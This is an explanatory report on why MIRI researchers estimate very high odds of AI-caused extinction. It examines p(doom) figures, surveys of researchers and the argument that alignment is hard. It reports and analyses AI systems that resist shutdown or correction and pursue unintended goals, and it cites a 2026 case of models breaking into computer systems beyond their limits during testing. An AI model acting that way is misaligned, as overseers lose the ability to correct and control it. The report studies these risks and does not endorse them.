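# Why researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of AI catastrophe so high

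## MIRI and what its researchers are estimating

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Its best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, and Nate Soares, its president. Both believe that if anyone builds AI far more capable than humans using anything like present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Many AI safety researchers elsewhere take that outcome seriously, but people who work with Yudkowsky and Soares tend to think it much more likely. They could agree because they have studied the problem longer than almost anyone, or because people in a small group with forceful founders tend to agree. To judge between these explanations, one must know what the group agrees about, and the probabilities its members and critics quote, usually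 called "p(doom)", do not all describe the same event.

### From building AI to warning against it

MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when Yudkowsky set it up with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was nearly the opposite of today's, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to a January 2024 strategy update by Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, the founders assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. Once Yudkowsky looked into how to give an AI good goals, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations outside its training. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly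 history, gives a slightly different account, in which the mission was to build *safe* advanced AI from the start and Yudkowsky's early writing already included a "default scenario" where an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, which led to the community blog LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research, in a programme called agent foundations. Soares, a former Google software engineer, is the primary author of most of that programme's technical agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. In 2017 the leadership, by then more worried that powerful AI might come soon, added a line of research that relied more on engineering.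 Soares wrote in December 2020 that this effort had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim".

ChatGPT then led newspapers and legislators to discuss extinction from AI, and MIRI reorganised in response. In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive, and Soares moved from executive director, previously the senior post, to president. MIRI's January 2024 update ranked policy and communications above research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. By May, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for a general audience. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch*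 (2026) describes continued work towards the same goal, including media appearances by its leaders and six new papers from its technical governance team, which has also drafted an international agreement against building superintelligence prematurely.

The January 2024 update includes one staff member's dissent from the change. This person thought that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage and that MIRI should aim technical arguments, ideally with empirical grounding, at government advisers and decision makers in the AI laboratories. People can disagree about strategy in this way while holding the same view of the danger.

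MIRI is also smaller than its reputation might suggest. In 2026 its *Team* page listed 26 people in leadership and staff. Besides Yudkowsky and Soares, eight had research titles, four of them in technical governance. Most of the others worked in communications or operations. Eight researchers, or ten with Yudkowsky and Soares, are too few to conclude much about agreement, so this report uses "MIRI-associated researcher" for anyone who has worked at MIRI or been formally affiliated with it, and the relationship is specified in each case. The term excludes people who only share MIRI's outlook or write on LessWrong.

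### What a p(doom) figure can mean

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as insiders' slang, but in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants, including Bourgon, for their p(doom).

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objected that nobody can tell what such a figure refers to. It might be the chance that AI kills us within five or ten years, or within 80 to 200. It might also be the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a human in all areas), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. Each version depends on a different factual dispute. For example, whether today's language models can lead to AGI matters a great deal when estimating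 the chance that AI kills us within five or ten years, but is irrelevant to the chance that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence.

The most common source of confusion is which event an estimate refers to. Extinction means that every human dies. "Existential catastrophe" is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include a future where people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems. A commenter on King's essay imagined a conversation between Alice, who gives 90 percent, and Bob, who gives 5. Both think that AI will very probably take control away from humans, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom, while Bob does not because he accepts it in exchange for progress. The 85-point gap comes from their definitions and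 hides their actual disagreement, which is about whether that exchange is acceptable. Figures that blend extinction with loss of control can also mislead. In a LessWrong discussion from August 2025, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one participant described people who give a p(doom) of around 45 percent when they put extinction at 20 percent and an AI takeover at 50. A listener could easily mistake the 45 percent for their estimate of extinction.

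MIRI's official position is conditional. *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Superintelligent here means substantially surpassing humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI gives no percentage in this statement and does not predict that anyone will build such AI. It thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

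A conditional estimate, one that holds given some assumption, can therefore sit far above the same person's unconditional one. If we set aside catastrophes that AI might cause without superintelligence, the two are related like this:

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(doom, given that someone builds it)

Suppose one researcher gives 60 percent to the building and 95 percent to doom if it happens, while another gives 95 percent to the building and 60 percent to doom. Both arrive at 57 percent. The first should put nearly all their effort into a treaty, because alignment work has so little chance of helping. The second should think a treaty close to hopeless, and alignment research a reasonable bet. (The numbers are invented, but this is how two people with opposite plans can report the same p(doom).)

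Conditional estimates also have a weakness, as a participant in the August 2025 discussion pointed out. Whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques available at the time, and someone who expects future techniques to be much safer than present ones may give a high conditional estimate of catastrophe while being fairly relaxed about the actual future. The scope of MIRI's claim therefore depends on what the words "anything like" cover in its formulation. The claim is close to a forecast if they cover most of what the laboratories might plausibly develop in the next decade, but much narrower if they cover only today's training methods.

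Even within MIRI, estimates of the chance of extinction by a given date can differ because researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive. When the organisation polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, the median answer was nine years, but one person said 52. If that person and a colleague who expected AGI in nine years both put the chance of extinction following superintelligence at 95 percent, they would still give very different estimates for extinction by 2040.

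The last ambiguity concerns whose opinions have gone into the number. An inside view is the probability that a person reaches from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view is the one they hold after also giving weight to what other people believe. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports both for one forecaster: 42.22 percent on the inside view, 17.42 percent all things considered. The second figure had gone up since the forecaster's previous estimate, mostly because of a decision to stop discounting the inside view so heavily, and only modestly because of new evidence about AI. (Some writers use "all-things-considered" simply to mean "unconditional". Here it always means that the person has taken other people's opinions into account.)

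This may be the most important distinction for judging a group. If ten colleagues each reach 95 percent separately on an inside view, ten people have checked the reasoning, but if nine of them have moved towards the tenth, it is misleading to count them as ten separate estimates. Nobody could tell which had happened from the figures alone.

### How far 99 percent is from 90

MIRI's critics and defenders both tend to lump together all probabilities above 90 percent, although differences that look small as percentages can be large as odds. A probability of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, and 99 percent is odds of 99 to 1, which is eleven times as high. Going from an even chance to 90 percent multiplies the odds by nine, so in odds the step from 90 to 99 percent is slightly bigger.

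Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong the evidence for that step must be. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. To go from 90 to 99 percent, a person needs evidence that is eleven times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that survives. This cuts their estimated chance of survival by nine-tenths, from 10 percent to 1. Forecasters sometimes use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because evidence then adds up instead of multiplying. In base ten, 50 percent is 0, 90 percent is 0.95 and 99 percent is 2.0, so the three are roughly evenly spaced.

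The difference between a 90 percent chance of extinction and near-certainty hardly matters for deciding whether to allow superintelligence, because anyone who believes the chance is 90 percent already has enough reason to refuse. Near-certainty here means a probability of 95 percent or more, or odds of at least 19 to 1. The difference does matter for understanding where the confidence comes from, because an argument strong enough to bring a careful person to 90 percent may be far too weak to bring them to 99.

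### Yudkowsky's case against trading numbers

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom). In the thread that started the August 2025 discussion, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping AI timelines at parties, and that they then invented p(doom) and swapped that instead.

He wants estimates of doom to be conditional on what people do, since their actions affect the chance of disaster. He also points out that people with the same number may have very different models of how things will go, as the two researchers at 57 percent do. He says most people asked for a number lack the elementary training in calibration (matching one's stated confidence to how often one turns out to be right) that would make it mean much. He calls the figures "pretty rough log-odds" and says people may harm their own thinking by forcing their intuitions into those terms, so he does not make himself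 think that way. A participant in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quoted his 2008 advice that "Numbers should come from numbers", which warned against presenting non-numerical judgements as probabilities.

Yudkowsky also thinks the figure works as "some sort of weird astrological sign" that tells others what kind of person you are, which puts social pressure on people who ought to be thinking about the facts. King made much the same point the year before, describing a high p(doom) as an in-group signal. Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

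Others in the discussion were not persuaded. One thought it "would be crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate when talking about the risk of an AI takeover, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's, which this participant considered overconfident. The replacement question was also criticized for not specifying whose policy it means, a treaty's or one regulator's, or whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10 percent or to zero. An answer to it also depends on a person's whole model, just as a p(doom) does. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number more modestly, as a quick way to find out which conversation to have. It argues that someone at an AI company who says less than 1 percent probably does not know the arguments, while someone there who says 80 percent already accepts the broad picture, so the useful thing to discuss is what they should do about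 it.

Yudkowsky seems right that two people giving the same number is poor evidence that they think alike. But his critics have the stronger case on whether to give numbers at all, because a listener cannot tell whether "grim" means 60 percent or 99. Specifying the event, the conditions and the date removes most of the vagueness.

The complaint that people use their estimates as badges is harder to address, and it bears directly on MIRI. If people choose a number partly to show where they belong, a group can converge on one without reasoning its way there. Still, MIRI researchers may agree mainly because the same arguments persuade them, chiefly that alignment is too hard to get right in time and that AI capabilities will at some point rise very sharply. They may also have picked up the same habits for turning arguments into probabilities. Selection may contribute too, because an organisation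 with a strong thesis attracts and keeps people who already believe it. Bourgon describes MIRI as people who "share a loose set of intuitions" and have teamed up. Some researchers may also move their estimates towards Yudkowsky's or Soares's out of deference.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A student might read Yudkowsky's posts, find the argument convincing, and apply to MIRI for that reason. After a few years there, she might estimate risk the way her colleagues do, and have gone from 85 percent to 95 partly because the people she most respects sound so sure. All four explanations would then apply to her estimate, and she might not be able to say how much each contributed.

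## What MIRI researchers have said and how closely they agree

Yudkowsky and Soares have both said many times that they think extinction is nearly certain unless governments step in. The rest of the staff have said much less in public. The best evidence about their views is a May 2021 survey in which five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Two were nearly certain of catastrophe, and the other three put the chance at 66 or 70 percent.

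### Yudkowsky's and Soares's estimates

Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that survival was "unattainable", and according to Lawfare his pessimism has remained stable since. His most precise figure, 99.5 percent, comes from a New York Times profile of September 12, 2025, which also ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. The reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave this as the chance that AI would kill the reporter, with no deadline. The profile does not date the meeting, and by the time it appeared Yudkowsky was refusing to give such figures ("Stop making up these numbers"), so the 99.5 percent is best treated as an old remark in conversation. He doesn't sound any less sure now, though. When the reporter asked about progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, Yudkowsky compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their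 mind about rocks falling off cliffs.

Soares told The Times in the summer of 2025 that the chance of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue. Other outlets misreported this. The headline of TASS's *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI* puts the risk "as high as 95%", which turns his minimum into a maximum. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) keeps his condition, but adds that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories share his view, on the grounds that they all signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement contains no probability. Hinton has suggested giving governments a figure of 10 percent over the next 20 years, though he has also put the "existential threat" at more than 50 percent.

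*The Problem* also reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response. MIRI first posted the document in February 2025 and repeated the figure when it posted the text to LessWrong that summer. This estimate assumes that governments do not act, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Companies might fail to build it even if governments left them alone, so a person who is 99 percent sure of the book's claim could consistently say 90 percent here.

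| Date | Who | Estimate | Event | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Yudkowsky, quoted by Lawfare | Survival "unattainable" | Humanity does not survive | None stated | None |
| February 2025 | Research leadership of MIRI | "Upward of 90%" | Human extinction | No aggressive near-term policy response | None |
| August 2025 | Soares, to The Times | "At least 95%" | Human extinction | Current trends continue | None |
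| Some time before September 2025 | Yudkowsky, in DT Next | 99.5 percent | AI kills the reporter | None stated | None |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book | No number; everyone "will die" | Death of everyone on Earth | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | None |
| October 2025 | Soares, on New Zealand radio | Likelier than finishing high school | Something AI does kills a person born today | None stated | About 18 years |
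| October 2026 | Soares, on a podcast | More than 50 percent | Humans are no longer around | None stated | Ten years |

The table's seven rows represent far fewer than seven independent opinions. Six come from Yudkowsky, Soares or both. The seventh comes from a "research leadership" that MIRI does not list by name and that presumably includes them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting the same event. Every row is about people dying, so none of their agreement comes from counting a loss of control as doom. It is less clear whether they agree on its probability. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is odds of 199 to 1, about ten times the 19 to 1 odds of Soares's 95 percent. But Soares said "at least" 95 percent, so his actual estimate could be anywhere above that.

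Soares's estimate has also changed over the years. In 2014, the year he joined MIRI, the Financial Times reported that he saw only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, Soares's chance of success later rose into double digits after the spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico impressed him. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that some of the key people were less on top of the problem than he had thought. His estimate therefore depends at least partly on how competent he expects people to be.

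### Why Soares can say "more than 50 percent"

In the last row of the table, Soares appears to have lowered his estimate. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that the podcast host Nicholas Thompson asked Soares whether there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares replied that the chance "we don't have a decade" now looked to him like more than 50 percent. A year earlier, he had given a figure of at least 95 percent.

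The difference is the deadline. For superintelligence to kill everyone within ten years, someone has to build it within ten years:

P(extinction within ten years) = P(someone builds superintelligence in time) × P(extinction follows in time, given that they build it)

If the last term is 95 percent, a 53 percent chance that superintelligence arrives in time brings the total to 50 percent. For the total to be 95 percent, Soares would have to be certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2036, but MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls the timeline "highly uncertain". MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. That range includes many dates after 2036. Soares also told Thompson that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable, so some of the remaining probability is presumably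 for futures where governments stop the technology.

He compared his confidence to watching someone play chess against Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's strongest player. He is sure who will win, but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison is about how the catastrophe would happen, but he is also less sure when it would happen.

The two figures are therefore compatible, but the lower one is not evidence for the higher. As with the two researchers at 57 percent, someone much less sure of extinction could reach the same total by being surer that superintelligence will arrive in time. The evidence for Soares's near-certainty has to come from his other statements. Thompson also chose the threshold and the period, so Soares only confirmed that his own estimate was higher.

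In October 2025, Soares considered it a good bet that someone born today is likelier to die from something AI does than to finish high school, according to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025). His 2026 answer is a stronger claim because it gives better-than-even odds within ten years instead of about eighteen. He may have become more worried about timing, or he may have been answering a different question. His 2021 estimate also had a deadline: he gave a 77 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070.

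### The survey of May 2021

The evidence about everyone else at MIRI comes mainly from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. He put two questions to about 117 people doing long-term AI risk research. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research (the research question), and how likely this is to happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended (the misalignment question).

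Bensinger explained that "too little" meant too little compared with an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. A person could therefore give a high probability on the misalignment question and a low one on the research question, if they thought that even this effort would fail or that the people building AGI would ignore its results.

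He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. Between May 3 and May 26, 44 people replied. Their mean answer was about 30 percent on research and 40 on misalignment, and the medians were 20 and 30. Bensinger's breakdown of the misalignment answers shows how far MIRI stood from the rest:

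| Affiliation given | Replies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 27.8% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 44.6% | 35% |

The five MIRI answers were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. All are far above the typical answer elsewhere, but only two are near-certain, and none is close to the mean of 80. Measured in odds, the split inside MIRI is wider than the gap between its less pessimistic members and other organisations. Going from 26 to 70 percent multiplies the odds by a little under seven, and going from 70 to 96 percent by about ten.

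Some of the anonymous comments help explain these numbers. One respondent, whose 66 percent on misalignment matches the lowest MIRI answer, gave only 26 percent on research. This person thought that builders might apply a solution to alignment badly or not at all, that safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible. Another, whose 96 percent matches one of the near-certain answers, said their answer would drop to about 85 percent if the question left out cases where the deployers didn't care what happened. At the other extreme, a respondent who put both risks at about 2 percent was 94 percent sure that humans would achieve AGI, so their optimism had little to do with doubting that the technology would arrive.

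The misalignment question also differs from the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in two ways. First, it does not assume that anyone builds superintelligence, which pushes answers down. Someone who saw a 75 percent chance that it gets built, and a 93 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, could answer 70 percent. Second, the question covers futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had, which pushes answers up. The three researchers at around 70 percent might therefore be closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than they look, or further away.

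The MIRI sample is also very small. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and only five replied and gave their affiliation, though others may be among the 17 respondents who named no employer. If one answer of 70% had been 96%, most of the MIRI sample would have been near-certain. Many respondents called their numbers unstable, and Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

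Still, the survey shows that not everyone at MIRI thought alike. In April 2022 Bensinger cited it to reject the claim that the whole research team put humanity's chance of success below about 5 percent, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed his reply. Bensinger also said he didn't think the range of views had changed much since the survey a year earlier. But he thought much of the research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, considered success very unlikely.

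### Why another survey found lower numbers

Three other researchers, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, ran a similar survey in August 2020 and published the results in 2021, shortly after Bensinger published his. They wrote to 135 people at AI safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, and 75 replied. The respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 23 percent, and the median was 10 percent. These estimates were lower than those in Bensinger's survey, although they should have been higher because the definition included deliberate misuse and wars that AI made worse.

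Bensinger's survey had a larger share of MIRI respondents, which explains some of the gap. Five of its 27 respondents worked at MIRI, compared with only one of the 43 people who told Carlier, Clarke and Schuett where they worked. But removing the five MIRI answers lowers Bensinger's mean only from 40 percent to about 35, which accounts for 5 points of the 17-point gap. The median among Bensinger's respondents at other organisations was still 26 percent, compared with 10 percent in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey.

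The answer format may explain more. Bensinger let respondents write any probability. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90 (95 and 100). Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers seem normal. Someone who believed 98 percent also had no accurate option. The wording differed as well. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", which some people may have misread as extinction. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, while Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of it.

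Bensinger's involvement may also have influenced the answers, since respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had followed the online argument that led him to run the survey. In that argument he had quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10 percent to something close to his research question. Only 11 of the 19 who qualified did, so if his involvement raised people's answers, it didn't raise them to the level he had predicted.

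Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed, and together they make the absolute numbers hard to trust. The comparison between MIRI and other organisations is more reliable, because everyone in Bensinger's survey answered the same questions in the same format.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked about a scenario close to the one MIRI fears, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of its probability since their first year in the field, though some may have done so only because they came to think other disasters would happen first. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares went from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier" over roughly the same years.

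### Evidence since 2021

Later evidence about the views of MIRI's staff is limited. In 2023 Bensinger published a chart on which people could mark their probabilities for separate claims, for example that AI will surpass the best human scientists by 2035, that it will disempower humanity within ten years of doing so, and that researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time. This avoids many of the problems with a single p(doom). But Bensinger filled in only his own answers and invited the public to add theirs, so the chart is little evidence of what his colleagues think. MIRI polled its researchers that autumn, but about when AGI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

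*The Problem* comes closest to a recent statement from the staff. It gives the "current view" of MIRI's research scientists that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 70 percent would have trouble endorsing that without a qualification. The less pessimistic researchers may have changed their minds by 2025, left MIRI, or accepted a simpler sentence for the sake of a clear public message. MIRI attributes the 90 percent figure only to its research leadership, so the document does not show how many of the others would go that high.

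Newer evidence about the people MIRI disagrees with comes from a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, where 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34. Nine of the 59 said 70 percent or more, so MIRI's 2021 answers would have been unusual in this group but not unique. The organisers did not break the results down by employer. One commenter objected that the invitations favoured people who shared a particular set of views, and another listed MIRI's circle among the groups with a different outlook. A different mix of guests might have raised the average, but the typical answer is far below any estimate that Yudkowsky, Soares or the five MIRI respondents have given for a catastrophe with no near deadline.

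## The argument that alignment is too hard to get right in time

MIRI's central argument starts from the claim that any AI capable enough to threaten humanity will pursue goals. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training, so developers can't determine which ones it ends up with. Most of those goals would leave no room for humans if a superintelligence pursued them. By the time anyone discovered the mistake, the AI would be too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky set this out at length in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), and *The Problem* and the 2025 book make the same case for a wider audience.

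Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He draws a comparison with neural networks, most of which for decades used sigmoids, complicated functions that transmit training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually found that a far simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to rely on methods that, like sigmoids, are more complicated and work less well than the ones researchers would eventually find.

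He also sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so pointing out that engineers never achieve perfect safety doesn't rebut his argument. He claims that present methods don't offer even a significant chance that anyone would survive.

### Why capable AI would pursue goals

In MIRI's sense, an AI pursues a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or emotions. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which plays to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans when something gets in the way. MIRI argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world require the same flexible planning and persistence. On this view, chatbots like the early ChatGPT seemed aimless for the same reason they couldn't manage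 a large engineering project, and AI will look more goal-directed as companies train it for longer tasks.

An AI is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so a capable enough AI has a reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with the general skill of working out how to get things done. He compares instilling it to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. Developers might get that answer on training examples, but he expects the exception to fail on unfamiliar problems. MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get shut down.

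Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, questioned whether planning has to be so relentless. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, an exchange with Soares about Carlsmith's 2021 report, he pointed out that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it. He suggested that an AI might design advanced machinery in a similarly narrow way. He also thought that a perfect butler could make plans to pursue objectives and still be deferential. Soares replied that a squirrel-like way of building world-saving technology would be the best hope anyone knows of, but that he didn't expect it to be feasible. He thought that making an AI "deferential all the way down" would take a mastery of its internals that nobody is close to.

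Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, wrote the best-known reply to *AGI Ruin*. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) argued that MIRI's failure to find a formula is little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because very few people have worked on the problem and he doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

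He seems right about the formula, but MIRI's link between ability at long tasks and persistence has held up better. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems without authorisation during security testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. That willingness is close to what MIRI expected of persistent problem-solvers. But the testers had deliberately run the models without their safeguards against hacking, and the models were working on tasks that people had set them. The incidents are evidence that persistence can override limits, but only weak evidence that the models have lasting goals of their own. Someone who thinks developers just need to train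 agents better would also have expected these incidents.

### What training leaves open

MIRI describes modern AI as "grown" rather than designed. Engineers write a learning algorithm that adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that developers do not understand how their own AI works and calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

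Training scores outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same outputs. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, discusses an example from the book's online supplement in his reply to a philosophy blogger's critical review of the book. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red doesn't necessarily care about red barns. It might instead care about the owner's approval or about bright colours, and the barn would look the same. MIRI also uses the example of a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him. The tiger has learned to associate certain actions with the whip, but it does not care about the trainer's survival the way he does.

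Specialists divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable AI to pursue. Inner alignment means getting a chosen goal into the AI. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because a badly chosen goal is dangerous only if developers can give an AI the goal they choose, and they are nowhere near being able to do that.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But a goal that fits every training example doesn't lower the AI's score, even if it would lead to disaster elsewhere, so training doesn't correct it.

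Christiano accepts most of this. He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it care about the reward. He adds that, at some level of ability, an AI with almost any motivation would score well in training, because scoring well helps it preserve its influence. He also agrees that an AI will learn an accurate model of the world more robustly than a general habit of being nice.

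Quintin Pope, one of Yudkowsky's most optimistic critics, accepts part of MIRI's argument. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he put his own estimate of doom at around 5 percent, but he agrees that training on an objective almost never produces a system that wants to maximise it. He argues that language models predict text in roughly the way that water runs downhill, and water doesn't look for chances to dig lakebeds deeper. If someone tells a model that it can influence which texts go into its future training, it doesn't simply pick the most predictable ones. MIRI infers from this that developers don't know what goals they are getting, while Pope infers that a system can be very good at something without becoming fanatical about it.

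An experiment that Anthropic published in May 2026 shows how the same training data can fit two different values. Researchers trained two models on different written specifications. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then trained both models further on identical conversations that expressed those preferences. Each model generalised to the value in its own specification.

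As MIRI's argument implies, the cheese conversations alone did not determine which value a model would learn. But Anthropic determined the value by explaining the preferences beforehand, so the experiment equally supports the view that developers can learn to choose an AI's values. It is also a toy example, because a taste for affordable cheese is much easier to specify and test than concern for humanity.

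### What the analogy with evolution can carry

MIRI's favourite evidence for this part of the argument is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the success of an individual's genes in later generations, including the copies in relatives. Humans instead pursue things that used to go along with it, such as sex and sweet or fatty food. When technology separated these from reproduction and good nutrition, people took up contraception and junk food. Yudkowsky stresses that humans had been intelligent for tens of thousands of years before contraception arrived in a burst of new technology, so an observer watching them until then would have had little warning. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, behaving as it was trained to until new abilities give it new options.

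Pope thinks the analogy tells us roughly nothing about AI. Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and reward circuits. Each person's values then form during their own life and disappear when they die. But AI training directly adjusts the numbers that store what the system has learned, including its values. Pope therefore sees ancient hunters and modern ice cream eaters as two separate training runs on different data, rather than one trained creature that started misbehaving in a new environment. Modern people get a reward every time they eat ice cream, so it is no surprise that they like it.

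He adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them value it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training. The practical lesson he draws from ice cream is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because modern methods often use a reward function that is itself learned, and developers don't know exactly what it rewards.

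Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training, whereas nobody directed natural selection. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that it would break down only at abilities far beyond those of current humans.

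Yudkowsky anticipated objections like these in *AGI Ruin*. He predicted that readers would find technical differences between natural selection and AI training, and would then give more weight to cases in which no general intelligence had emerged. Natural selection is the only process of this kind that has produced general intelligence, and the humans it produced did not keep to the original target. Reviewers of the 2025 book still complained that it offered comparisons in place of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company that their critics say will destroy the world, made this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). When the blogger made a version of it, Harms replied that the book does give simple arguments, and that it spends so many words on intuition because newcomers find that most useful.

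The human case proves that a process that selects hard for one result can produce an intelligence that pursues other things, and that the difference can stay hidden until new options appear. But it can't show how often this happens, because it is a single case and nobody was supervising. Contraception is equally easy to explain whether someone puts the chance of alignment failure at 30 percent or 95 percent. Pope's distinction also weakens the inference from human history to a trained AI in a new setting. It leaves intact the warning that a learner will pick up whatever its rewards reinforce, including in situations the designer of those rewards never considered.

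### Why most goals would leave no room for humans

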